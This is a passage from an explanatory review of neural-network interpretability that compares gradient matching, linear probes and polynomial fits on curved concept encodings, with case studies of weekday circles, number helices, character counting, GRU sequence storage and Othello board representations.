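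### Twelve Siamese networks

Patel and Wetzel applied gradient matching to the one-neuron bottlenecks of Siamese networks trained with the triplet loss, which are the hidden neurons for which the method matters most. For moving particles, the anchor and the positive were measurements at two points on one trajectory, and the negative came from another trajectory. For matrices, fields and spacetime events, they created the positive by applying a random transformation to the anchor.

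| Data | Inputs | True concept | Retrieved formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 matrices | 4 | A₁₁ + A₂₂ | (A₁₁ + A₂₂)/(−0.878) |
| 2×2 matrices, equal traces | 4 | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| 3×3 matrices | 9 | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ |
| 3×3 antisymmetric matrices | 9 | A₁₂² + A₂₃² + A₁₃² | A₁₂A₂₁ + A₂₃A₃₂ + A₁₃A₃₁ |
| 4×4 matrices | 16 | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ |
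| Electric and magnetic fields | 6 | E₁B₁ + E₂B₂ + E₃B₃ | E₁B₁ + E₂B₂ + E₃B₃ |
| Potential ½x² | 2 | ½v² + ½x² | v² + x² |
| Potential sin x | 2 | ½v² + sin x | v² + sin x + sin x |
| Potential ½x² + ¼x⁴ | 2 | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Potential ½x² + exp(x + 1) | 2 | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| Potential −1/r² in two dimensions | 4 | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
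| Spacetime events | 4 | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | x₁² + x₂² − (t² − x₃²) |

Every retrieved formula is a multiple of the true one on the data, apart from small errors in two constants. Doubling ½x² + ¼x⁴ gives x² + 0.5x⁴, but the search returned 0.513 instead of 0.5. Doubling exp(x + 1) adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the exponent, so the constant there should be 1.693, but the search returned 1.684. The multiple is negative in five of the twelve rows because the neuron's output falls as the concept's value rises.

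The antisymmetric matrices don't fill the input space, which could have made the network's gradients unreliable. The random transformation happened to help because it usually destroys the antisymmetry, so the positives included matrices in which A₁₂ and A₂₁ vary separately. On an antisymmetric matrix, the retrieved products A₁₂A₂₁, A₂₃A₃₂ and A₁₃A₃₁ equal −A₁₂², −A₂₃² and −A₁₃².

In Patel and Wetzel's plots, most of these encodings are curved, except those of the traces. The twelve correct formulas therefore show that the method can work on distorted hidden neurons. They are weaker evidence that it would work on an unknown concept, because for each task Patel and Wetzel chose the formula on the Pareto front that most closely matched the known answer. They observe that the loss often falls most steeply at this formula, which implies that there are exceptions, and they don't report how many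 of the twelve formulas a fixed rule would have selected.

The choice can be hard, as it is for the potential ½x² + ¼x⁴. One formula on its front used exp(x²), whose Taylor series begins 1 + x² + ½x⁴. Up to the fourth power, this matches twice the true potential, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. The gradient directions of v² + exp(x²) and v² + x² + ½x⁴ differ by less than one degree at x = v = 0.5 and by about six degrees at x = v = 1. Someone who didn't know the potential would need accurate gradients at fairly large x to reject the exponential.

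When a network had learned only a polynomial approximation, Patel and Wetzel widened the sampling range, but this also takes some knowledge of the answer. A researcher who doesn't know that the correct formula contains a sine could mistake the polynomial for the correct concept. Such a researcher could repeat the search on several ranges and check whether the formula stays the same, but Patel and Wetzel didn't test this.

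All twelve concepts have short formulas, even those with 16 inputs. The trace of a 4×4 matrix takes 7 nodes, and E₁B₁ + E₂B₂ + E₃B₃ takes 11. The determinant of a 3×3 matrix would take 29, just under the limit in Wetzel's classifier experiments, but Patel and Wetzel stopped at the 2×2 case.

### Would simpler methods have failed?

Patel and Wetzel say that most other interpretation methods will fail on the curved encodings. The January 2025 version of their paper doesn't test this, as it reports no linear probe, polynomial fit or direct symbolic regression on the twelve neurons. They consider a comparison impossible because, they say, no other general method extracts unknown concepts from latent spaces as formulas. But polynomial fits and direct symbolic regression also produce formulas without needing a candidate concept, and both can be tried on the same neurons even if they fail.

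Polynomial fits might have done quite well. Nine of the twelve concepts are polynomials of degree one or two, and a curved φ does not always spoil such a fit. Suppose that the entries of a 2×2 matrix are independent and have standard normal distributions, and that a neuron outputs the hyperbolic tangent of the determinant. Its output stays between −1 and 1, so the encoding flattens out strongly at both ends. The best polynomial of degree two is nevertheless

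0.42 (A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁),

with an R² of 0.81. The distortion lowers the score but leaves the formula intact.

The reason is symmetry. Reversing the signs of both entries in a row reverses the signs of the determinant and the neuron's output. The term A₁₁² doesn't change, so it can't be correlated with the output. Applying the same argument to the other row and to the columns rules out every term except A₁₁A₂₂ and A₁₂A₂₁. These two play equivalent roles, so their coefficients must be equal in size and opposite in sign.

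Without this symmetry, the fit can be wrong. If φ treats positive and negative determinants differently, the polynomial can include squares of the entries. In the spacetime interval, time and space don't play equivalent roles, so a curved φ could give t² and x₁² coefficients of different sizes. For the potentials sin x and ½x² + exp(x + 1), no polynomial in x and v is exact. In principle, gradient matching has an advantage in these cases. For most of the table, the claim that other methods fail needs to be tested by experiment.

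The earlier Siamese study gives a partial answer, because it includes three of the twelve concepts: the spacetime interval, angular momentum and E·B. A simpler method was enough there, as degree-two polynomials recovered all three from the neuron's output with an R² of at least 0.989. The encodings could differ between the two studies, which used different losses and had particles moving in different potentials, but the earlier result shows that these three concepts do not have to be encoded along a strong curve.

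Patel and Wetzel suspect a publication bias towards linear encodings. Such a bias would explain why earlier successes look so easy, and their own plots are some evidence for it. With the same type of network and several of the same concepts as the earlier study, they mostly found non-linear relationships between output and concept once they had a method that didn't depend on linearity. But nobody knows how many failed attempts have gone unpublished. The earlier study also doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since it reports the failed polynomial fit to the energy in full. To measure the bias, someone would have to train many networks on many concepts and report the R² between output and concept for each one, whether or not the interpretation succeeded.

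The two gradient-matching studies do not seem to have been independently replicated, and other groups use different methods on similar problems. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that networks often appear not to have learned physics because the measurement distorts the representation, for example when researchers retrain the network on another task. Its method, the Non-Invasive Physical Probe, leaves the network frozen. Linear readouts extract conserved quantities from the activations of networks trained without labels, and symbolic regression then finds formulas for those quantities.

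This order of steps relies on the linear readout to remove the concept's non-linear distortion before the symbolic search begins. That can work in a wide layer, but with a one-neuron bottleneck the readout would pass φ on to the search unchanged. Neither approach has been tried on the other's networks. Testing them there would show how often the distortion of single neurons persists in a whole layer.

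## Concepts encoded along curves in several neurons

A one-neuron bottleneck forces a network to place all values of a concept on a single line. A wider layer has more room, so the values can also lie along a curve that runs through several neurons' outputs. The equation f = φ(g) then becomes

h(x) = γ(g(x))

where h(x) is the list of activations and γ is a curve with one point in activation space for each value of the concept g. If γ never passes through the same point twice, we can recover the concept from the layer. How well the usual methods work depends on the shape of the curve.

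### Reading a circle

Suppose two neurons output cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the position of a day of the week on a circle. Monday is at 0°, and each day is a seventh of a turn after the one before. If we number the days from 0 to 6, the best linear probe for the day's number predicts 3 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ.

| Day | cos θ | sin θ | Number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
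| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 6 | 4.00 |

The probe's R² is 0.66. Any weighted sum of the two outputs rises for half a turn and falls for the other half, while the day's number rises from Monday to Sunday and then drops back to 0 in a single step.

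Linear probes for cos θ and sin θ have no such problem. Together they give the angle, so a researcher who suspects a circle can find it by linear regression, even if its plane is tilted across thousands of neurons. Linear classifiers can also recognise each day. The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a cut-off of 0.8 picks out Monday. But no linear classifier can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because the line segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the one from Tuesday to Thursday.

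In a real layer, the average activations for the seven days rarely lie exactly in a plane. Seven points can span up to six dimensions, and if they span all six, a linear function can assign them any seven values, including 0 to 6. A linear probe on a whole layer could therefore predict the day's number well even if the days vary mostly along a circle, as long as noise doesn't hide the small deviations from the plane.

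Methods for single neurons do worse because one coordinate isn't enough to identify a position on a circle. A neuron that outputs cos θ has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. It encodes only how far a day is from Monday, so isotonic regression can't recover the day from it.

Gradient matching needs a continuous input, so consider a ball on a spring with position x and velocity v. Let θ be the angle of the point (x, v), which tells us how far the ball is through its oscillation. If one neuron outputs cos θ and another sin θ, their gradients are

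∇cos θ = −sin θ ∇θ and ∇sin θ = cos θ ∇θ.

At the point (3, 4), for example, ∇θ is (−0.16, 0.12), and the neurons' gradients are (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072). All three lie along the same line, but the first neuron's gradient points the opposite way from ∇θ.

The short formula v/x equals tan θ, and its gradient points in the same direction as ∇θ wherever x isn't zero. For the cosine neuron, Wetzel's loss for v/x is 0 on half of the circle and 4 on the other half, so it averages 2, which is worse than the loss of 1 for a constant. The search would instead return something like x/√(x² + v²) for the first neuron and v/√(x² + v²) for the second. Both formulas describe their neurons correctly, but the researcher still has to notice that they depend on the same angle.

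If we ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, as *AI Feynman 2.0* does, v/x would get a perfect score on both neurons. We can also detect the shared angle without a formula, by checking whether the two neurons' gradients lie along one line at every input. This check works only if the two neurons encode nothing else, so in a wide layer we have to find the plane of the circle first.

The method has a more basic problem in language models, whose inputs are words. There is no input between "Monday" and "Tuesday" at which to measure how a neuron responds to the day, so researchers rely on probes and interventions.

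### Days and months in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known circles. To exclude supposed two-dimensional features that are just two simpler features, the paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and different breeds of dog are rarely active together. The two coordinates of a circle are uncorrelated but not independent, since sin θ must be 0 whenever cos θ is 1.

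To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A circle needs many dictionary entries, one for each part of its circumference, and these entries point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped similar entries and scored each group on how hard it was to split. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, an early language model, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century were all circular and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Most of the other high-scoring groups had no obvious interpretation, and the researchers did not determine whether interpretable irreducible features are rare or the search missed them.

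To study whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked three models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10.

For the two larger models, a linear probe was trained to map a layer's top five principal components to cos θ and sin θ. The activations were then moved to another day's point on the circle, and everything outside the circle's plane was set to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. When the activations were placed elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

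The model therefore uses the circle to identify the day the prompt mentions, but it doesn't necessarily add two days by rotating the circle. A 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for such problems, which is compatible with reading the starting day from a circle.

Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activations slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, and concludes that the weekdays are better described as seven separate states.

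Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average activations, one for each day of the week. They moved along the curve in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on the output. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues reproduced these only when they intervened close to the output, where the model has few layers left to amplify or suppress a change.

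The time of day did shift the activations around the circle, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day along the curve changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along the direction that separates late from early times, with the part along the circle removed, changed it by one to two hours. The model evidently uses the time of day, but the information it uses is encoded in a direction almost perpendicular to the circle.

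Activations didn't fall in the gaps between days when a sentence was uncertain between two days, either. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", they stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the circle. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted all seven days together and hardly rotated them.

If the days are seven separate points, the shape of γ between them has no meaning, and a smooth formula fitted to the circle would describe a curve that the model doesn't use. The result may not extend to continuous quantities, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work. They also found that weekday names in the model's output account for a substantial part of the step pattern, but not all of it.

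### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have many more values than weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activations for a number a with

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

where C is a matrix and the period T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term is a straight line, and each period adds a circle. The circle with period 10 depends only on the last digit, and the one with period 2 only on whether the number is even. A line combined with one circle forms a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

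Circles make it possible to add numbers by adding angles. On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36°, so 38 is at 288° and 45 is at 180°. The angles add up to 468°, which is the same position as 108°, or 3, the last digit of 83. The step is not linear in the activations, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

contains products. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in the model GPT-J copy both helices to the last token of the prompt, and later feedforward layers combine them into the helix of the sum.

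To test whether the model uses the fit, they ran the model on an addition problem and replaced its activations for the first number with the fitted activations for a different number. The table shows how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the new problem, as a percentage of the increase from using the real activations for that different number. Each increase comes from the layer where it was largest.

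| Task | Nine principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix did better than the nine principal components, even though they capture as much of the variance as any nine directions can. It did worse on the last three tasks, so Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models may also store numbers in other ways.

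The helix shows that a linear probe can succeed while missing part of how a model encodes a concept. In an early layer of GPT-J, the main principal component rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99, then jumps at 100. A linear probe could read numbers from 0 to 99 from this component. But a polynomial fit that includes the line, along with powers up to a⁹, achieved only 37% of the effect of the real activations on addition, while the circles without the line achieved 82%. A researcher who relied on the probe might conclude that the model encodes numbers along a line and miss the circles, which matter most for addition.

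### Counting characters

Language models can also represent a count along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model is not given the width directly. It adds up the lengths of its input tokens and represents the running character count on a curved surface with few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" this surface. The researchers compare the dictionary entries that cover the surface to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each respond to one location.

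A model can tell similar counts apart more easily when it encodes them along a curve than along a straight line. If all activations stay within a distance of 1 of the centre, neighbouring counts out of 100 are about 0.02 apart on a line and 0.06 apart on a circle. A curve that winds through more dimensions can separate them further.

The follow-up project *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar entries in open models. Each entry's activity rises to a peak at one position in the line and then falls. Like the cosine neuron, a single entry doesn't encode the count by itself, and its correlation with the count can be close to zero. The project also found that automatically generated labels often didn't describe what these entries do.

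A linear probe on all the entries together can still read the count. For example, if each entry's response is a triangle that falls to zero where its neighbours peak, then at a count of 43, an entry that peaks at 40 has the value 0.7 and one that peaks at 50 has 0.3. Weighting each entry by the position of its peak gives 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43, and the same weights work for every other count in the range. No weights on the two dimensions of a weekday circle can recover the day's number in this way, because the circle closes on itself.

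### Position stored as magnitude

In all the cases so far, linear probes can read the concept, or at least simple functions of it, such as cos θ. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an encoding that linear methods could not read. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and store their memory of it in a single list of numbers, the hidden state. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, so the hidden state after the last token had to hold the whole sequence.

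All the networks learned the task, getting at least 95% of sequences fully correct. To find out how they stored the tokens, Csordás and colleagues tried to change one or more tokens in the hidden state and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. They looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in one intervention, and for each pair of neighbouring tokens in another. In a third, they assumed that all positions share the same directions and differ only in scale.

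| Neurons in hidden state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The small networks store a sequence much as a decimal number stores digits. The sequence 3, 7, 2 fits into the single number 0.372, where the size of each digit's contribution gives its position. If all digits are equally likely, a linear probe on this number can recover the first digit with an R² of 0.99 but the second with an R² of only 0.01. Reading the second digit requires identifying the first and subtracting its contribution. A network that repeats a sequence in order can do this easily because each token it outputs becomes its next input, and it can then remove that token from the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues compare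 this to peeling an onion.

The small networks probably store tokens this way because they have few dimensions. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a separate direction for every combination of token and position would require 270 directions in 48 or 64 dimensions. When all positions share the same directions, 30 are enough.

The hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of token vectors, so we can calculate it from the sequence with a linear function, but recovering the sequence from the hidden state requires a non-linear one. Garg and colleagues' distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility fits this case well.

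A more flexible probe, a small feedforward network that predicted all positions at once, also failed on the 64-neuron GRUs. The probes that succeeded decoded one token at a time and used it to decode the next. An isotonic fit was enough to undo the distortion of a single neuron, but here the probe also needs the right decoding procedure.

The intervention on scale also worked on large networks that store each position in its own subspace, so its success alone isn't enough to tell which encoding a network uses. For the small networks, the failure of the linear interventions is stronger evidence. Csordás and colleagues checked that the same linear method worked on small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs. It's unclear how far the finding extends, because this encoding only gives access to tokens in a fixed order, and it was the sole solution only in the two smallest network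 sizes. The researchers suspect that language models could use something similar, since they also have far more features than dimensions, but they didn't test any.

### Othello and the choice of concept

In another case, the curvature disappeared when researchers described the concept differently. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as "A4", and the model learned to predict legal moves. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

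Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, got the error rate down to 1.7%. On a model with random weights, the non-linear probes were wrong at least 25% of the time, so they weren't simply computing the board from the moves. By changing the model's activations until the non-linear probes classified the squares as a different board, Li and colleagues could make the model predict moves that were legal on the new board. They concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

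In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model for a slightly different concept, whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Concept | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white or empty | 98.7% |
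| Linear | mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter so much, let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if m·t is 1 and white if it is −1. If the layer stores m and t along separate directions, no linear probe can compute a disc's colour, because colour depends on the product m·t, as in Lee and Kondor's example with two numbers.

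The size of the errors fits this explanation. In Li and colleagues' data, always guessing "empty" is wrong for 53% of squares. A probe that identifies every empty square and assigns each disc a colour at random would be wrong half as often, about 26.5% of the time. The linear probes on trained models had error rates of 20% to 25%, only a little better, so they had learned very little about colour.

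Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. To change the owner of a disc, they added the direction to the activations and counted wrong predictions among the model's top moves. They found an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' non-linear method and 2.72 without an intervention. Because the non-linear method had worked almost as well, its success did not indicate that a simpler description existed.

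The directions don't explain everything the model does, because in the second half of the game it often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the complete board. Other studies still support the main result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several language models with a method that needs no board labels and correctly matched up to 99% of board positions.

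A simple check could have suggested the labels "mine" and "yours". When Black is to move, black discs are the player's own, so a linear probe for colour trained only on those positions would have been as accurate as the probe for ownership. The same is true of a probe trained only on White's turns. If a linear probe fails on the full dataset but succeeds on subsets of it, the concept probably combines a linearly encoded quantity with whatever distinguishes the subsets.

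Nanda and colleagues compare this to a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call the encoding non-linear, but gravity depends on the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural concept. For a single neuron, the two descriptions differ only in φ, because either quantity determines the other. In Othello, the two descriptions differ by more than a distortion, because converting "mine" into a colour requires knowing whose turn it is.

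### How common each kind is

Lee and colleagues sort the literature on the linear representation hypothesis by type of evidence, listing eleven papers with examples of linear representations and six with counterexamples. Two of the six describe circles for days and months, and two describe spirals, one for numbers and one for the elements in the periodic table. Another is the GRU study, and the last reports that DINOv2 and GPT-2 represent some features by how close the activations are to certain central points.

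These counts are weak evidence of how often networks use each kind of encoding. A paper can cover one concept or dozens, and linear tools find linear representations most easily. Nearly 40 other papers in the survey assume the hypothesis to justify their methods, and studies that don't look for curves won't report them.

The linear examples are also a weak test of whether φ is straight. Most involve yes-or-no concepts or pairs of opposites, such as gender, truthfulness, or positive and negative sentiment. Few involve clearly graded quantities, such as latitude, longitude and release dates. The counterexamples mostly concern quantities with an order or a cycle, where curvature is easier to see.

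In their survey, Lee and colleagues observe that researchers have found non-linear representations most often in the last layer and linear ones most clearly in the middle. This is odd because the theoretical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer. The pattern rests on few cases, and the number helix doesn't fit it. Lee and colleagues count the helix as a last-layer result, but Kantamneni and Tegmark had already found it in the output of GPT-J's first layer.

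### Are curved features still linear?

Engels and colleagues first published their paper as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They later added "One-Dimensionally" to the title, a change that reflects a dispute about what linearity means. The hypothesis had combined two claims, that features correspond to directions and that each feature has only one direction. According to Csordás and colleagues, Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the modern form of the hypothesis, replied in 2024 that the first claim matters more.

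On this view, a circle is compatible with the hypothesis. Its activations have the form cos θ · v₁ + sin θ · v₂, a sum of two fixed directions with varying strengths, and linear probes can recover both strengths. A helix has the same structure but needs more directions. Engels and colleagues accept this and describe their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace. The GRU result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the small networks have no separate subspace for each position.

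The reply has almost no content if a feature may use any number of directions. Any arrangement of the seven weekdays is an exact sum of a constant and three circles, on which successive days are one, two and three sevenths of a turn apart, respectively. A fit with all three circles would therefore succeed whatever the model had learned. Finding that a single circle captures most of the variation between days is informative, because this isn't true of most arrangements.

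Kantamneni and Tegmark controlled for this problem by fitting the same helix to the numbers in a random order. Replacing the activations with this fit no longer produced the right answers. More generally, Lee and colleagues suggest that anyone who claims a feature is linear should name the model, the layer, the exact feature and the data, and state whether they mean that a linear function can read the feature or that the model uses it. For days of the week on a circle, the exact feature could be the day's number, which a linear probe in the plane reads with an R² of 0.66, or the pair (cos θ, sin θ), which it reads perfectly.
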